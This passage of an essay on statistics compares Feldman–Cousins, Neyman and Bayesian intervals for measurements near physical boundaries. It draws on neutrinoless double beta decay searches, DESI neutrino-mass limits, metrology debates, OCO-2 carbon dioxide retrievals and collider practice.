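For θ = 0.5 the set runs from −2.5 to 2.2, so we keep 0.5 when the reading is −2. For θ = 1 it runs from −1.2 to 2.8, so we drop 1. For θ = 0, every negative reading has the highest possible ratio, 1, and the set is all readings below 1.64. We therefore keep 0 for any negative reading, and the interval is never empty. Feldman and Cousins's table gives 0 to 0.62 for a reading of −2.

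| Reading | Central 95% interval | Feldman–Cousins 95% interval | 95% upper limit, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.96 to 1.96 | 0 to 1.96 | 1.96 |
| −1 | −2.96 to 0.96 | 0 to 1.10 | 1.41 |
| −2 | −3.96 to −0.04 | 0 to 0.62 | 1.05 |
| −3 | −4.96 to −1.04 | 0 to 0.42 | 0.82 |

Feldman and Cousins call these intervals unified because the same rule produces upper limits for small readings and two-sided intervals for large ones. Physicists had often chosen between the two after seeing the data. Suppose someone quotes a 90% upper limit for readings below three standard deviations and a central 90% interval otherwise, and treats negative readings as zero. Coverage is then only 85% for true values between 1.36 and 4.28. The unified rule removes the need to choose but weakens some limits. For a reading of 0, the 90% upper limit rises from 1.28 to 1.64.

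The ratio also helps with a different complaint. Zech, in *Frequentist and Bayesian confidence intervals*, imagines an earthquake that happens at 10 hours and two theories that predicted its time, one as 7.5 ± 2.25 hours and the other as 50 ± 100 hours. Central 68% intervals reject the first theory and keep the second, although the observed time is 26 times as probable under the first. Ranking by R keeps the first theory and rejects the second.

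### Objections to the unified intervals

Unified intervals are never empty, but they can be very short after an unlucky result. In 1998 the KARMEN neutrino experiment recorded no events when it expected a background of 2.88, which gave a unified 90% upper limit of 1.08 on the signal. Roe and Woodroofe argue that the limit should be near 2.3 whatever the expected background, because zero events means zero signal events.

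Zech illustrates the same point with a garden of apple and pear trees. The owner looks out before dawn and sees no fruit on the ground. He sets a 90% limit of 2.3 on the average number of apples that fall in a night. His wife, a classical statistician, says he should lower it to allow for the pears he expected, although there are no pears. Zech gives these 90% limits for a count of zero:

| Expected background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
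|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard confidence limit | 2.30 | 1.30 | 0.30 | −0.70 |
| Unified limit | 2.44 | 1.61 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| Flat-prior limit | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

If a team publishes a limit and then finds a way to remove its background, it has to report a weaker limit, even though it still has no events.

Feldman and Cousins reply that such objections treat a confidence interval as a statement about the probability of θ. An empty detector is less probable when the expected background is higher, and the limit reflects that. They recommend that a team with fewer events than expected also publish its sensitivity, the average limit such an experiment would get with no signal. With two events and an expected background of 3.5, for example, the limit is 2.7 and the sensitivity is 4.6. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* objects that it is unclear how readers should combine the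 two numbers. It also warns that a short interval may mislead more than an empty one, because nobody would mistake an empty interval for a real limit.

Zech answers that one need not be a Bayesian to expect two experiments with the same information to give the same result. The reply is fair, but the principle also counts against some Bayesian intervals. With the Jeffreys prior, the limit when a detector records no events still depends on the expected background.

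The ranking can also give odd results for single readings. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* gives an example in which the true value is 0.5. The unified 90% interval contains this value after a reading of −1.6 but not after a reading of 1.9, although 1.9 is more than three times as probable. Zech adds that the rule can produce intervals with gaps if the error distribution has long tails, and that a boundary on one quantity can shrink the interval for an independent quantity.

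Another of Zech's objections seems to be mistaken. In his example, a position that must lie between −1 and 1 is measured as 0 with an error of 1.1. Zech says no 68% interval can have the right coverage unless it covers the whole range. But the four steps above, with both boundaries included, give an interval from −0.79 to 0.79, and intervals built this way have 68% coverage for every allowed position.

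Roe and Woodroofe's first remedy was to count only repetitions in which the background did not exceed the number of events observed. This gave a limit of about 2.42 when no events were observed, whatever the expected background. But Cousins found that the corresponding method for a continuous measurement excluded θ = 0 after every positive reading, which would be wrong half the time if θ were zero. Zech points out that the bound on the background is not an ancillary statistic, so Cox's argument does not justify holding it fixed. Roe and Woodroofe then turned to the flat prior, which they defended partly by the coverage of its intervals.

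### The missing prior

The Bayesian critics are right that coverage over all repetitions is a poor guide to some individual intervals. Their two main examples are convincing because they do not depend on a particular prior. If θ cannot be negative, the interval from −3.96 to −0.04 has probability zero, and if two bubbles are more than half the submarine's length apart, the hatch must be between them. Frequentists can respond to both cases without a prior, although the unified interval for a reading of −2 is still a poor measure of what the physicist has learned.

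The Bayesian limit of 1.05 depends on the prior. If θ is the square of a mass and the prior is flat in the mass instead, the limit is 0.73. A prior flat in θ² gives 1.49. The failure of the central interval gives no reason to prefer one of these limits to the others. Neyman and Fraser asked where the prior comes from, and that question would remain even if every confidence interval were useless.

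Morey and colleagues quote the statistician Arthur Bowley, one of Neyman's first critics, who suspected that the method was a "confidence trick" because it did not give the chance that the parameter lies within the limits. But Bowley added that to find this chance we must first judge how likely the possible values are, "the very thing that is supposed to be eliminated". Zech also rejects the standard confidence limits without accepting arbitrary priors, and recommends intervals based on the likelihood alone. These avoid both problems, but Zech concedes that they do not come with a probability.

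## The dispute in actual experiments

The choice of prior matters most when an experiment finds little or nothing, as in searches for a rare nuclear decay. Physicists conducting such searches have published their limits under two different priors.

### A decay that nobody has seen

In double beta decay, two neutrons in a nucleus turn into protons, and the nucleus emits two electrons and two antineutrinos. If neutrinos are their own antiparticles, a nucleus could occasionally emit the two electrons alone. Nobody has seen this happen. Between 2011 and 2019, the GERDA experiment looked for this second kind of decay in germanium-76 at an underground laboratory in Italy. The two electrons would carry all the energy of the decay, so a signal would appear as a narrow peak above a nearly flat background.

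Agostini, Araujo and colleagues (2020), in *Final Results of GERDA on the Search for Neutrinoless Double-β Decay*, found no peak and set lower limits on the half-life. They expected only 0.3 background events in the region of the peak during the main phase of the experiment, so GERDA was very close to the empty detector in the section on default priors. As in that example, the decay rate is proportional to the square of a mass, here an effective neutrino mass. The 90% limit is 1.4 × 10²⁶ years with a prior flat in the rate and 2.3 × 10²⁶ years, 1.6 times as long, with a prior flat in the mass. For a completely empty detector, the same change of prior strengthens the limit by a factor of 1.7. GERDA's frequentist limit is 1.8 × 10²⁶ years.

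A larger experiment, LEGEND-200, has taken over GERDA's equipment. *First Results on the Search for Lepton Number Violating Neutrinoless Double Beta* (Acharya, Ackermann and colleagues, 2025) reports its first year of data. LEGEND-200's data alone give a lower limit on the half-life of 0.5 × 10²⁶ years, with both the frequentist analysis and a Bayesian analysis using a prior flat in the rate. The team also combined these data with those of GERDA and a third germanium experiment, the Majorana Demonstrator. The table gives the 90% limits in units of 10²⁶ years, and a longer half-life is a stronger limit.

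| Analysis | GERDA alone | Three experiments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Bayesian, flat in the decay rate | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Bayesian, flat in the neutrino mass | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Median frequentist limit expected with no signal | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The combination has twice as much data as GERDA. The frequentist limit improved by 6%, while the limit with a prior flat in the rate improved by 36%. Someone who compared GERDA's 2.3 with the combined 1.9 would conclude that the extra data had made the limit worse. Results from different experiments are therefore comparable only if both used the same method and prior.

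The frequentist limit and the flat-rate limit agree for the combined data but not for GERDA. Given the detection efficiencies that Agostini and colleagues report, GERDA's frequentist limit corresponds to about 2.2 signal events and its flat-rate limit to about 2.8. As in the earlier counting examples, a frequentist limit can drop below 2.30 events when there are fewer background events than expected, but a flat-rate limit cannot. The agreement in 2025 therefore depends partly on the particular data, which included an event close to the expected energy.

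*Probing Majorana neutrinos with double-β decay* (2019) notes that other reasonable priors typically give stronger limits than a prior flat in the rate. This justifies the flat prior as a cautious convention, but the prior is strange as a description of belief. The maximum rate it allows corresponds to a half-life of 10²⁴ years, so about 94% of the prior lies on half-lives below 1.8 × 10²⁵ years, which earlier germanium experiments were already sensitive enough to test. This doesn't distort the limit, because GERDA's data rule out such short half-lives anyway. The limit depends on how the prior divides its weight among the remaining low rates, and the flat prior divides it differently from the alternatives.

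For the neutrino mass, the choice of prior matters less than nuclear theory. Since the decay rate is proportional to the square of the mass, a factor of 1.6 in half-life is a factor of 1.3 in mass. To convert a half-life into a mass, physicists need a number from nuclear theory, and its published values vary so much that GERDA's frequentist mass limit is a range, from 79 to 180 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). Acharya and colleagues give a similar range, 75 to 200 meV. They also did a Bayesian analysis that treated the nuclear number as a nuisance parameter, with a prior taken from one recent calculation that included its own theoretical uncertainties. This prior led to a more cautious result, a single limit of 320 meV, which is weaker than any in the frequentist range.

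### Neutrino masses below zero

Cosmologists can measure the sum of the three neutrino masses because neutrinos affect how the universe has expanded. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies to trace that expansion. *Constraints on Neutrino Physics from DESI DR2 BAO and DR1 Full Shape* (Elbers, Aviles and colleagues, 2025) combined DESI's second data release with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Under the standard cosmological model, with a prior flat from 0 to 5 electronvolts (eV), it reported a 95% upper limit of 0.064 eV on the sum.

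Other experiments have measured how neutrinos change from one type to another. The results determine the differences between the squared masses and imply that the sum of the masses is at least 0.059 eV, or at least 0.10 eV if the masses follow the less favoured "inverted ordering". The cosmological upper limit is therefore only slightly above the 0.059 eV minimum.

The frequentist analysis shows why. For each value of the sum, Elbers and colleagues adjusted all the other parameters to fit the data as well as possible and recorded the quality of the fit. The resulting curve, called a profile likelihood, is close to a parabola. They extended the parabola below zero and found that the best fit would be at −0.036 eV, with a standard error of 0.043 eV.

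This is almost exactly the bounded measurement from the earlier sections, with a reading 0.84 standard errors below zero. If we put a flat prior on the positive values and treat the error as normal, the 95% limit is 1.49 standard errors, or 0.064 eV, the same as in the full Bayesian analysis. The Feldman–Cousins rule again gives a shorter interval, with a limit of 0.053 eV.

| Analysis of the same data | 95% upper limit on the sum |
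|---|---|
| Feldman–Cousins | 0.053 eV |
| Bayesian, flat prior from 0 | 0.064 eV |
| Bayesian, flat prior from 0.059 eV | 0.105 eV |
| Bayesian, flat prior from 0.10 eV | 0.135 eV |

The Bayesian limits depend mostly on where the prior starts, and the scale on which it is flat has little effect here. When Elbers and colleagues used a prior flat in the mass of the lightest neutrino and assumed the normal ordering, the limit on the sum of the neutrino masses was 0.101 eV, close to the 0.105 eV from a prior flat in the sum.

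The prior's starting point of 0.059 eV comes from laboratory measurements, unlike the flat prior of a search with no earlier evidence. A Bayesian who wants to use everything we know should therefore quote 0.105 eV. But that number looks unremarkable, and a reader can't tell from it that the best fit is at a negative mass. The problem is easier to see with a prior that starts at zero, because about 93% of the posterior then lies below 0.059 eV in the normal approximation. Elbers and colleagues call this feature of their baseline analysis unsatisfactory.

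The Feldman–Cousins limit of 0.053 eV is below the laboratory minimum of 0.059 eV, so taken literally it excludes every possible value. If the sum is 0.059 eV and the parabola is accurate, a best fit of −0.036 eV or lower would occur about 1.4% of the time. The limit is better evidence that something is wrong, or that the team was unlucky, than it is evidence about neutrinos.

To measure the conflict without the boundary, Elbers and colleagues repeated the Bayesian analysis with an "effective" mass that can be negative and a prior flat from −5 to 5 eV. The result was −0.10 eV, with an uncertainty of about 0.05 eV, which conflicts with the laboratory minimum at three standard deviations. The parabola alone gives a conflict of only 2.2 standard deviations, but it is extrapolated from positive masses. A negative result would mean an undetected error in the data or a fault in the cosmological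 model; they do not claim that neutrinos have negative mass.

If dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe, can change over time, the Bayesian limit rises to 0.163 eV and the Feldman–Cousins limit to 0.177 eV. The best fit is then slightly positive, and the Feldman–Cousins limit is the weaker of the two. Both limits are compatible with the laboratory minimum. The choice of cosmological model therefore changes the limit by a factor of about 2.5 or more, while the choice between a flat prior from zero and a frequentist method changes it by less than a quarter.

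*Cosmological implications of DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) used newer microwave data from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope and found the same pattern. The posteriors peaked at zero, the best fits under the standard model were negative, and the Bayesian and frequentist results agreed well.

*Cosmological neutrino mass* (2025) argues for the frequentist method on the grounds that profile likelihoods are free of prior and volume effects. A volume effect can arise when a Bayesian averages over the other parameters. A mass can then gain probability because many combinations of those parameters fit the data fairly well with it, even if none gives the best fit. The profile likelihood uses only the best-fitting combination for each mass. This avoids a prior over the other parameters but does not remove the difficulty at zero mass, where the analysis has to use the Feldman–Cousins rule.

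A stronger limit may also reflect a lower best fit instead of more precise data. When Elbers and colleagues added galaxy-clustering information to the first DESI data release, the frequentist limit fell from 0.064 to 0.053 eV, but the standard error fell only from 0.056 to 0.053 eV. Most of the improvement came from the best fit moving further below zero.

The opposite happened in *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026). With very little information from the microwave background, the 95% limit was 0.54 eV, up from 0.41 eV with the first data release alone. The peak of the posterior moved from an extrapolated value of about −0.09 eV to about 0.03 eV. When the team included the microwave data in full, the limit was 0.062 eV, almost unchanged from 2025. Such changes are easier to follow if a team publishes the best fit and its standard error along with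 the limit.

### The dispute over measurement standards

Calibration laboratories face the same problem when they measure something small. D'Agostini quoted the international guide to measurement uncertainty in support of subjective probability. A 2008 supplement to the guide describes every input by a probability distribution and calculates an interval for the result. Measurement specialists have since argued about how often such intervals should contain the true value.

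In 2010 Robin Willink simulated repeated measurements of a small quantity that cannot be negative. The error was normal with standard deviation u, and the intervals came from a flat prior on the positive values. We can calculate the success rate of the central 68% interval directly:

| True value, in units of u | Share of 68% credible intervals that contain it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 42% |
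| 0.5 | 73% |
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 68% |

Mana and Palmisano (2014), in *Interval estimations in metrology*, try to resolve what they call Willink's paradox. Willink held the true value fixed and let the reading vary, whereas the percentage attached to a credible interval applies to a fixed reading. They therefore ran a different simulation:

1. Choose a true value in any way you like, and draw a reading from it.
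2. Shift the true value by whatever amount would turn that reading into the one actually observed.
3. Discard the shifted value if it is negative.
4. Otherwise, check whether it lies in the credible interval for the observed reading.

In this test, the interval contained 68% of the accepted values. When Mana and Palmisano tested the Neyman interval the same way, it did badly, with a success rate of zero for any reading below −u.

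They are right that the two percentages answer different questions, which explains why the simulations disagree. Their claim that the flat prior "emerges naturally" from their procedure, without anyone assuming it, is less convincing. The second step gives equal weight to errors of the same size wherever the true value is, which amounts to assuming a flat prior on that scale.

The assumption can fail in a real laboratory. Suppose the true values of the objects it measures follow an exponential distribution with a mean of u/3, so that small values are much more common than large ones. After a reading of 1u, the flat prior gives a 68% interval from 0.46u to 2.10u, but only about 31% of the objects that produce this reading have true values in that range. A laboratory with good records could discover this and estimate a better prior, as in empirical Bayes, but one without records cannot tell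 whether its 68% is right.

A laboratory also can't easily repair the confidence interval by leaving out impossible values. If it throws away wholly negative intervals and measures again, the share of intervals that contain a true value near zero rises from 68% to about 81%. The increase is smaller for larger true values, so the actual rate depends on the unknown quantity. Cutting off the negative part of an interval makes its confidence level ambiguous. Mana and Palmisano show that, after a reading of zero, the interval from 0 to u could have been cut from an interval with any confidence level between 34% and 84%.

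Mana and Palmisano conclude that the question of which method is best is ill-posed. A laboratory that sells many intervals and wants a fixed share of its customers to receive a correct one should use Neyman's method. Someone who has to act on a single result needs the posterior, as metrologists did when they chose a value of the Planck constant to redefine the kilogram. Mana and Palmisano want laboratories to publish at least the spread of possible readings, because different users will combine the result with different information.

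### Carbon dioxide from space

The OCO-2 satellite measures how sunlight changes as it passes through the atmosphere, and NASA uses the results to estimate the average concentration of carbon dioxide in the column of air below. Many atmospheres would produce nearly the same light, so the standard method chooses among them using a normal prior for carbon dioxide at 20 heights and for other quantities such as surface pressure, the reflectivity of the ground and airborne particles.

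Patil, Kuusela and Hobbs (2020), in *Objective frequentist uncertainty quantification for atmospheric CO2 retrievals*, tested what happens when this prior is wrong. They simulated 10,000 atmospheres with properties estimated from satellite data near Lamont, Oklahoma, in October 2015. The average of these atmospheres differed from the average that the prior assumed. They also replaced the full physical model with a linear approximation, so that they could calculate the coverage of each 95% interval exactly:

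coverage = Φ(b/s + 1.96σ/s) − Φ(b/s − 1.96σ/s)

Here σ is the posterior standard deviation, 1.01 parts per million (ppm), and s is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated measurements of the same atmosphere, 0.69 ppm. The bias b is the average error of the estimate for that atmosphere. It depends on how much and in what ways the atmosphere differs from the one the prior assumes.

If the bias b is zero, coverage is 99.6%, because the interval allows for a bias that is not there. Coverage falls to 95% at a bias of 0.84 ppm. In the simulations, the bias was usually positive and averaged 0.57 ppm. Most intervals therefore had coverage above 95%, but coverage was below 95% for 12% of the atmospheres, and the lowest was 79.0%.

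Most of the bias came from errors in the prior for surface pressure, one type of airborne particle, and carbon dioxide high in the atmosphere. The prior was also far off for carbon dioxide near the ground, but this had almost no effect on the estimated average, so an analyst who checked only the largest errors in the prior would have missed the main sources of bias.

These results are less damaging to the Bayesian method than they first appear. From the reported biases and standard deviations, we can calculate that about 97% of the intervals contain the true value when we average over all the simulated atmospheres. That would largely satisfy Fraser's oracle, even though the prior is wrong. But neighbouring columns of air are alike, so they have similar biases. In one simulated area of about 8 by 16 kilometres, coverage fell from one corner to the opposite one and was below 95% at 55% of the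 64 locations. In another, it was below 95% at all 64. Scientists looking for sources of carbon dioxide, such as a city, could mistake a shared bias for a real difference in concentration.

Patil and colleagues propose an interval that needs no prior distribution. It runs from the lowest to the highest average concentration among all the atmospheres that fit the data closely enough and have no negative concentrations or pressures. In their simulations, coverage was very close to 95% for every atmosphere they tried, but the intervals averaged about 11.2 ppm in length, compared with 3.94 ppm for the standard method.

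Better information about nuisance parameters would shorten the intervals. If a separate instrument measured the surface pressure with a standard error of 0.5 hectopascals (about 0.05% of normal pressure), the average length would fall to 6.9 ppm. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, Patil and colleagues divide that 5% between the pressure measurement and the satellite data. The method uses outside knowledge that has its own error rate, so nobody has to invent a distribution.

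The new method had good coverage in the simulations, but there is no proof that it always will. An earlier proof for intervals of this kind appears to be wrong, and other statisticians have found a counterexample in a related problem. Patil and colleagues also say that the low coverage is not necessarily a fault from a Bayesian point of view. They attribute it to the prior, which pulls the estimate towards the prior mean, and add that a common frequentist method does the same and would have even lower coverage.

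### Practice at particle colliders

Particle physicists often avoid taking a side. They tend to choose priors based on the coverage of the resulting intervals, a use of Bayesian calculation that Cousins describes as "a technical device for frequentist inference". They can check the coverage by simulating the experiment at many possible true values.

The two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, commonly use profile likelihoods. To get an approximate 68% interval, physicists keep every parameter value for which −2 log L is within one unit of its minimum. Cousins applies this method to an experiment that records three events and has no background. The table compares his interval for the expected count with three others.

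| Method | 68% interval after three events |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.6 to 5.1 |
| Standard confidence interval | 1.4 to 5.9 |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 2.1 to 5.9 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 1.7 to 5.3 |

The interval from a flat prior matches the standard confidence interval at the upper end but not at the lower, so the flat prior works better for setting upper limits than for claiming that a signal exists.

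Lyons (2013) says in *Bayes and Frequentism* that Bayesians are supposed to report results for several plausible priors. The germanium experiments did this with two priors and also published a frequentist limit.

With plenty of data, the choice of prior hardly affects the result. Lyons gives the example of the Z boson, a heavy particle whose mass physicists measured as 91,188 MeV with an uncertainty of 2 MeV. Changing from a prior flat in the mass to one flat in its square moves the posterior by about 0.00004 MeV. ATLAS and CMS likewise did not need to argue about priors when they first combined their data on the mass of the Higgs boson and found 125.09 GeV.

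Claims of discovery are different. Cousins warns that Bayesian and frequentist conclusions about whether a particle exists can disagree, especially with large data sets. Suppose a signal is either absent or has a strength between zero and 1,000 standard errors, with a flat prior over that range, and the measured strength is three standard errors above zero. If there were no signal, a result at least that far from zero in either direction would happen only 0.27% of the time, which many physicists would consider strong evidence of a signal. But the flat prior spreads its probability so thinly that the observed result is about 4.4 times as probable with no signal as with one. If the range were only 100 standard errors wide, the result would instead favour a signal by about 2.3 to 1. More data would not resolve the disagreement if the new result were also three standard errors above zero, because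 the standard error would be smaller and the same range of strengths would span more standard errors.
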